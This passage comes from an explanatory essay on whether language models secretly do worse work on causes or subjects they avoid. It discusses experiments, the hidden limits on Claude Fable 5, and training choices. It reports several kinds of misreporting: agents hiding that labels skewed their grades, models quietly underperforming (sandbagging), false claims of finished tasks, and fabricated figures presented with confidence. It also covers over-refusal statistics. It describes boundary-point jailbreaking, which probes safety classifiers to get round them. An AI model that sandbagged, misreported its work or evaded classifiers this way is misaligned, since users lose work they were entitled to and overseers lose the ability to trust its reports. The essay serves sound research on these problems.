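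*Value Leakage* reports a related bias in a grading task with no stated consequences for training. The researchers had coding agents grade a set of answers that all came from one model but were labelled with the names of several. Every agent tested scored answers higher when they were labelled with the names of more capable models. Anthropic's Claude Code also preferred answers labelled as coming from an old Claude model to those labelled GPT-4o, and OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two sets. The agents mostly didn't disclose that the labels had affected their scores. Telling them to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

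### Work for causes a model disfavours

Few users ask a model to help train other models, but many more ask for an essay or a translation on behalf of some person or organisation. The model might do worse work if it dislikes the cause. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first had each model choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as adopting different policies or saving people from different countries. They used some of these choices to work out a ranking, which correctly predicted about 94% of the rest.

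They then asked for essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations. Each prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. The model had ranked that outcome either high or low. Three other models judged pairs of results without seeing the outcomes attached to them.

The models' preferences made no detectable difference to the quality of their work. Work for the favoured outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), and more than half of the 8,400 comparisons were ties. The judges could detect extra effort, since prompts that urged the model to do its best led to the better work 76.8% of the time. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the same experiment, notes that the models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa much more highly than Western Europeans. Such preferences are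 troubling, but they didn't lead to detectably worse writing.

Earlier research suggests something similar. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models' preferences affect their behavior when they are not told to act on them. Zhou and Ackerman report that it found preferences predicted donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

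Zhou and Ackerman got a different result with harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. They attached these causes to the same writing tasks and removed any refusals. The remaining work won only 40.5% of decided comparisons with work from prompts that named no sponsor (95% confidence interval 35.7% to 45.3%). Grant abstracts dropped the most, winning 29.9%. They were about 20 words shorter, and a separate AI grader found them weaker on risks and on how to evaluate the project. Incident reports won 46.9%, a shortfall from 50% that could easily be due to chance.

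This is the closest research on released models has come to showing covert underperformance around avoided subjects. The judges didn't know about the sponsor, and each comparison involved the same task. The models sometimes refused, but many of their other replies were weaker. A developer might want a model to refuse work that would fund something harmful, but would probably not want it to write a worse abstract without saying so.

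The harmful prompts added a sponsor as well as a harmful cause, so comparing them with prompts that named a harmless sponsor would isolate the effect of the harm. The filter may also have missed brief objections in some replies, which would make those replies openly limited help rather than covert underperformance. Avoidance training may not have caused the drop, since a model could learn from ordinary text that people put less effort into causes they find repugnant. If the drop disappeared in helpful-only models, avoidance training would be a much more likely cause.

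Models may also give up sooner on behalf of recipients they like less. *Value Leakage* describes an exploratory experiment in which researchers told three models to send a small sum in bitcoin, using a payment tool that always failed. Excluding refusals, the models tended to try more times before stopping for recipients they rated highly. The correlation between rating and number of attempts was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only about 15 recipients, chance would produce a correlation at least as strong as Gemini's roughly one time in ten. A user would learn that the payment had failed, but not that the model might have kept trying for a different charity.

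A model can do worse work for a particular group without being reluctant to help. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models were less accurate at judging credibility when the material concerned North Korea. Their F1 score was 0.16 below average, and the drop appeared across models, languages and prompts. The models may have learned from less varied text about North Korea than about other countries. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) attributes much of the poorer service that some groups receive to how developers collect and filter training data. A model trained mostly on standard English would probably serve speakers of other dialects less well even if nobody had trained it to refuse anything.

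## Open refusal or hidden limits: choices in training and deployment

Probably nobody planned the weaker grant abstracts for harmful causes. But in June 2026, Anthropic deliberately weakened a model's answers on one subject without telling the users who received them, then reversed the policy within days. This case shows what users lose when a developer hides a limit, though it can't show that avoidance training has side effects, because the limit was deliberate. Developers face a related choice during training, because how they teach avoidance may affect how open a model is about what it leaves out.

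### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, a model then available only to vetted partners, but Anthropic added classifiers, automated checks for restricted subjects. If a classifier detected work on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities from its answers, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, replied instead and the user saw a notice.

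Anthropic handled a fourth subject, the development of frontier language models, differently. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a post written the day after the release, reproduces the original policy. Fable would still answer these requests, but less effectively, and the user would see no notice. Anthropic listed three kinds of method:

- changing the prompt before the model reads it
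- steering the model's activations as it runs
- fine-tuning a small number of weights and leaving the rest alone.

Anthropic's examples of restricted work included building pretraining systems and designing machine-learning chips. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It worried about speeding up rival developers whose safeguards might be weaker than its own. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but it argued that a technical limit would also work on those most willing to break the terms.

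The model's announcement didn't mention this policy. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that the policy was in one paragraph of a 319-page system card, the document in which Anthropic describes a model's safety tests. Researchers found it within hours. The critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Anthropic then told Fortune that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

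By 11 June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 described a visible switch to an Opus model instead. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quoted the company's promise that users would see every switch. He welcomed this but thought Anthropic should drop the restriction altogether, which it did not do.

### What a small share of traffic can hide

The 0.03% estimate gives little information about how often the classifier was wrong. Suppose one request in 10,000 concerns frontier development and the classifier flags all of these, but also wrongly flags two in 10,000 of the other requests. It would flag 0.03% of traffic. Its error rate on ordinary requests would be 0.02%, yet two thirds of the weakened answers would go to people doing permitted work.

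The estimate also averages over customers who never ask about the subject. If the affected organisations sent a typical amount of traffic, they would account for less than 0.1% of the total, so the limits could apply to 30% or more of their requests. Companies that build AI probably send much more traffic than a typical customer, which would lower the 30% figure. But a machine learning engineer would still run into the limits far more often than once in 3,000 requests.

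*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* first objects that users can't report mistakes they can't see. Complaints about earlier Claude models had helped Anthropic reduce needless blocks. The author also feared that the limits could expand without anyone outside noticing. Friends who worked on AI safety couldn't tell whether their research would trigger the limits, so they hesitated to use Fable at all.

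A comment on the post shows that a weakened answer can be hard to spot. After Anthropic made the limits visible, the commenter asked Fable to check and fix possibly incorrect math in a published machine learning paper, and got a notice that Opus 4.8 had taken over. The work was good enough that the commenter wouldn't have known without the notice. Checking another team's math is different from building a pretraining system, so the classifier probably made a mistake, and the notice let the user see it.

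### Whether the damage stayed in place

Anthropic expected the hidden limits to have "minimal behavioral impact" apart from making Fable less effective at developing frontier models. This was more plausible than it would be for avoidance training, which changes the weights that answer every request. The hidden limits applied only after a classifier had flagged a request, so other users still got the ordinary model.

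Even so, the limits could have worsened other work inside a flagged conversation. Suppose an engineer asks for code to train a model across many computers and, in the same message, a payment script for the company's website. A change to the model's activations or weights might make both pieces of code worse. In the earlier experiment on Phi-3 Mini, forcing a single feature to a high value roughly halved exam scores, which suggests that the effects of such changes can be hard to confine.

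According to Anthropic's revised system card, early prototypes of the hidden limits caused repeated reasoning failures, and the model showed apparent distress. Making a model less useful on one subject can therefore disrupt its reasoning in ways its developer didn't want. Anthropic doesn't report whether the failures also occurred on permitted tasks. It found that the model showed no more apparent distress with the released limits than without them, but this comparison didn't measure the quality of the model's work.

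The company was unusually well placed to run such a test, because it could have switched the limits on and off in the same model and compared the results on frontier development, a student's machine learning exercise and an ordinary payment script. Worse work on the exercise or the script with the limits on would be spillover, and no difference in training data could explain it. Anthropic has published no such comparison, so nobody outside the company knows whether a model made less useful on one subject stayed fully useful on related ones.

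### The case for silence

The best argument for hiding a limit is that visible blocks help attackers. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* gives the example of boundary-point jailbreaking, a method from the UK AI Security Institute. It repeatedly alters a prompt, checks whether the classifier flags each new version and builds on the versions that get through. An attacker gets a clear signal from a notice after every attempt, but not from a slightly worse answer.

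As a rough example, suppose hidden limits reduce a model's success rate on checkable coding tasks from 80% to 65%. An attacker would need about 140 answers with the limits and 140 without them to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. This is a serious obstacle to an automated search, which would need about 140 answers for each prompt it tried instead of the one needed to spot an open refusal.

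However, a rival company could easily pay for a few hundred answers to find out which subjects trigger the limits. One commenter on the post expected Chinese developers to do this within hours. Another doubted it, because a company that had never seen Fable's full ability on such work might not recognise a weakened answer. A researcher with one disappointing script is much less likely than such a company to discover the limits, so hiding them does the most harm to users whom Anthropic never meant to restrict.

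The post also calls it puzzling that Anthropic used visible blocks for biology and cybersecurity, where a successful attack could do more immediate harm. If hidden limits were clearly safer, the company would presumably have used them there first.

Anthropic has since made probing expensive in another way. According to *Refusals and fallback*, its guide for programmers, it charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model has written anything. It does this for requests blocked because they involve frontier model development, biology or an attempt to extract the model's reasoning, in order to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. Anthropic says that mistaken blocks are uncommon in these categories. Someone whose request is blocked by mistake still has to pay, but at least knows that it was blocked.

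### What later Fable models do

Anthropic has kept the visible approach in its later models. Its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which covers Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, lists a narrow set of frontier development tasks that trigger a switch, now to Claude Opus 5. The user sees a notice, and a label on the reply shows which model wrote it. If users turn off automatic switching, a blocked request pauses the conversation instead. They can also report blocks that seem wrong. All of this information comes from Anthropic, and outsiders can't easily confirm that no hidden limits remain.

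The company has also made some of its visible blocks more precise. In August 2026, it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says that the new model's cybersecurity classifiers make fewer mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch. If the blocks had been silent, users could not have seen the problem or judged the improvement, though Anthropic might have made these changes even without complaints, since it can measure errors itself.

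Visible switching also makes test results easier to interpret. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work in a computer's command line, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Anthropic reports that Fable switched to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of its attempts. If those attempts had gone as well as Opus's attempts usually do, and the rest as well as Mythos's, Fable would have scored:

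0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 ≈ 86.9%

The other 2.6 points could be chance, or the flagged tasks may have been harder than average. Without the switching rate, a tester would see only that Fable did slightly worse than Mythos and might conclude that Fable was less capable.

The switch can give the user worse results. In one of Anthropic's tests, which asks models to speed up the training of a small language model, Mythos 5 made training about 70 times faster on average, compared with 33 times for Opus 4.8. These figures are only a rough guide to how much worse the results would be, because Fable's classifiers might not flag that task and Opus 5 has since replaced Opus 4.8 for such requests.

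Openness also depends on the companies that build products on Claude. When their software uses Anthropic's automatic fallback, the response includes the name of the model that wrote it, but customers see this only if the software shows it to them. After a switch, Anthropic may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. These replies still include the model's name but not the usual marker of a switch. A customer who asks a flagged question and then a permitted one could therefore get an older model's answer to both without knowing.

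### A rule against hiding effort

Training can also encourage a model to be open about its limits. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, rules out secretly withholding effort. The rule applies only to Claude's choices, so it didn't stop Anthropic from imposing the hidden limits on Fable. To a user, those limits would have looked the same as Claude breaking the rule.

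The evidence on whether the rule works is mixed. Anthropic's automated monitoring of Mythos 5 during early internal use found no cases of sandbagging on tests. But a helpful-only version of the model considered refusing or underperforming on some biology tasks that could be harmful. This happened on a small fraction of tasks, and Anthropic doesn't think it changed the conclusions. Several Claude models also broke the rule in the labelling tests that Anthropic published in July 2026.

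Mythos 5.1, released in September, was less likely than earlier Claude models to claim falsely that it had finished a task. But it was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and it more often followed instructions to state something it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low. These tests measure honesty and deliberate sandbagging, but they don't compare the quality of Claude's work near an avoided subject with its work elsewhere.

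A rule about secretly reducing effort also can't help much if the model doesn't know that it is doing worse. In one example from ordinary work, a test of speeding up a small model's training, Opus 4.8 did considerably worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, which achieved a speed-up of about 51 times. Opus 4.8 typically made one round of further improvements, judged the result good enough and stopped, apparently too early. Its best attempts came close to those of Opus 4.7, so Anthropic suspects that it had the skill but used it less consistently. The comparison with Opus 4.7 revealed the shortfall, and nothing suggests that avoidance training caused it or that Opus 4.8 was hiding anything.

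Developers might be able to train models to report such habits. In April 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced "introspection adapters", which train a language model to report behaviours it learned during fine-tuning. The method also worked on models they had fine-tuned in very different ways. If it worked for side effects of refusal training, a model could report that it writes worse code for certain clients. That would require the model to have some internal trace of the habit, and nobody appears to have tested this.

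### Rewarding partial answers

The safe-completion training that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in 2025 multiplies an answer's helpfulness score by its safety score, so safe, partial help can earn a high reward. But users may find it hard to tell a partial answer from a complete one unless the model states what it left out.

The reward doesn't guarantee that it will. Suppose a permitted question about laboratory safety looks slightly dangerous, and the grader scores three possible answers as follows. The figures are invented.

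| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Partial, with a note about what is missing | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Partial, with no note | 0.65 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

The grader scores the partial answers above the complete one because it is too cautious about the subject. Of the partial answers, the one with no note scores higher if the grader finds it slightly more helpful, perhaps because it reads more smoothly or seems more complete. Training would then favour covert underperformance on a permitted question.

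This would be fairly easy to correct. If the grader took 0.3 off the reward whenever it noticed an undisclosed omission, it would have to notice only about one in six for the honest version to earn more reward on average. Detection can be this poor because adding a note lowers the model's reward so little. In the earlier chemistry example, the alternative was much riskier for the model, so the grader had to catch more than half.

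OpenAI rated safe completions for safety and helpfulness but did not compare them with the best answers the model could give. No published study appears to have made that comparison on permitted questions, or counted how often partial answers included a statement of their limits.

### The wording of refusals and the reasons behind them

Small changes to refusal examples can make a model much less likely to refuse harmless requests. Kim and Kim tried removing the refusal sentence, moving it, and changing the explanation. One version of the explanation named the act the user had asked about ("Counterfeiting money is illegal"), and another referred only to "this kind of behavior". The table gives the percentage of requests the trained models answered. The harmless requests come from XSTest, and each figure for harmful requests is the higher of two test results.

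| Training replies to unsafe requests | Harmless: Llama | Harmless: Mistral | Harmful: Llama | Harmful: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence, then explanation | 39 | 49 | 2 | 1 |
| Refusal sentence within explanation | 58 | 57 | 3 | 3 |
| Explanation, then refusal sentence | 60 | 60 | 4 | 3 |
| Explanation only | 71 | 75 | 6 | 6 |
| Explanation only, general wording | 66 | 69 | 3 | 4 |
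| Explanation only, naming the act | 80 | 83 | 5 | 8 |

Removing the refusal sentence gives better results than moving it to the end, but it may make the avoidance less open. When asked how to blow up a house, the model trained only on explanations warned that this was illegal and dangerous. It did not explicitly refuse, but it was obvious that it wasn't going to help. On a request that is only partly sensitive, the model could similarly give a warning followed by an incomplete answer, and the user might not realise that it had withheld anything.

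Putting the refusal sentence last may be a good compromise. The training examples still included an explicit refusal, and Llama kept about two thirds of the improvement and Mistral about two fifths. Kim and Kim didn't test whether this made the models more open about giving partial answers.

Their other result supports teaching a model reasons along with rules. Compliance with harmless requests rose by 14 points in both models when the explanations named the forbidden act instead of describing it vaguely. A model that has learned that counterfeiting is the problem should be less likely to avoid a shopkeeper's question about recognising forged notes. The specific explanations also slightly increased compliance with harmful requests, especially in Mistral.

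Anthropic has applied a similar idea to a model's rules as a whole. *Model Spec Midtraining* (May 2026) trained models to understand the document that sets out how they should behave, and reports that this improved how they generalised from later alignment training. *Teaching Claude Why*, published the same month, examined how well safety training carries over to new situations, using simulations in which models might act against the people they work for. Such misconduct is different from writing a careless payment script. Better generalisation could plausibly reduce both, but this would need to be tested.

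Kim and Kim came closer to measuring lost quality, because their judge didn't count partial refusals or overly cautious replies as compliance, but a weak answer that looked like a normal attempt would still have counted. Their general tests are also hard to interpret. On MMLU, the version of Llama trained only on explanations scored 46.5%, about 6 points below the version that also learned the refusal sentence. The explanation-only version of Mistral scored 50.9%, about 4 points above its counterpart. MMLU has roughly 14,000 questions, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain either gap. The opposite results suggest ordinary variation between training runs rather than a consistent effect of the refusal sentence, but checking this would take repeated runs.

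### Keeping hazardous knowledge separate

A developer could also reduce the need for refusals by controlling what the model knows. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Anthropic, July 2026) studies a way to confine knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses to particular modules, which the developer can switch on or off. An earlier Anthropic study, *Beyond Data Filtering*, confined dangerous knowledge to a subset of the weights so that developers could easily remove it after training.

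If a public model lacks the knowledge needed to make a pathogen more dangerous, its developer has less reason to train it to refuse every question that sounds like virology, which should reduce any side effects of refusal training. The developer could still turn the module on for approved laboratories, whereas unlearning or filtering the pretraining text would remove the knowledge for everyone who uses that model.

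The main risk is removing too much knowledge. In experiments, unlearning damaged harmless answers close to the forgotten material while barely changing general exam scores. Similarly, removing a module that contains hazardous virology might also remove facts that a medical student needs. A model that had lost those facts wouldn't be covertly underperforming, but the student would be no better off unless the model admitted that it didn't know.

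Current models don't always indicate when they lack knowledge. When specialists tested Mythos 5 on chemical weapons, it presented figures with equal confidence whether it had found them in a source, estimated them or made them up. The testers could tell the difference only by recalculating the figures. If a model without its virology module behaved the same way, the developer would have replaced open refusals with confident guesses.

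Switchable modules would make covert underperformance easy to investigate. Researchers could ask the same harmless medical questions with the module on and off, grade the answers without knowing which was which, and count how often the model disclosed a gap in its knowledge. They could also give matched prompts to a modular model with little refusal training and an ordinary model with a lot, and look for weaker work near the restricted subject. So far, researchers have studied how to control what a model knows, and they appear to have published no results on covert underperformance.
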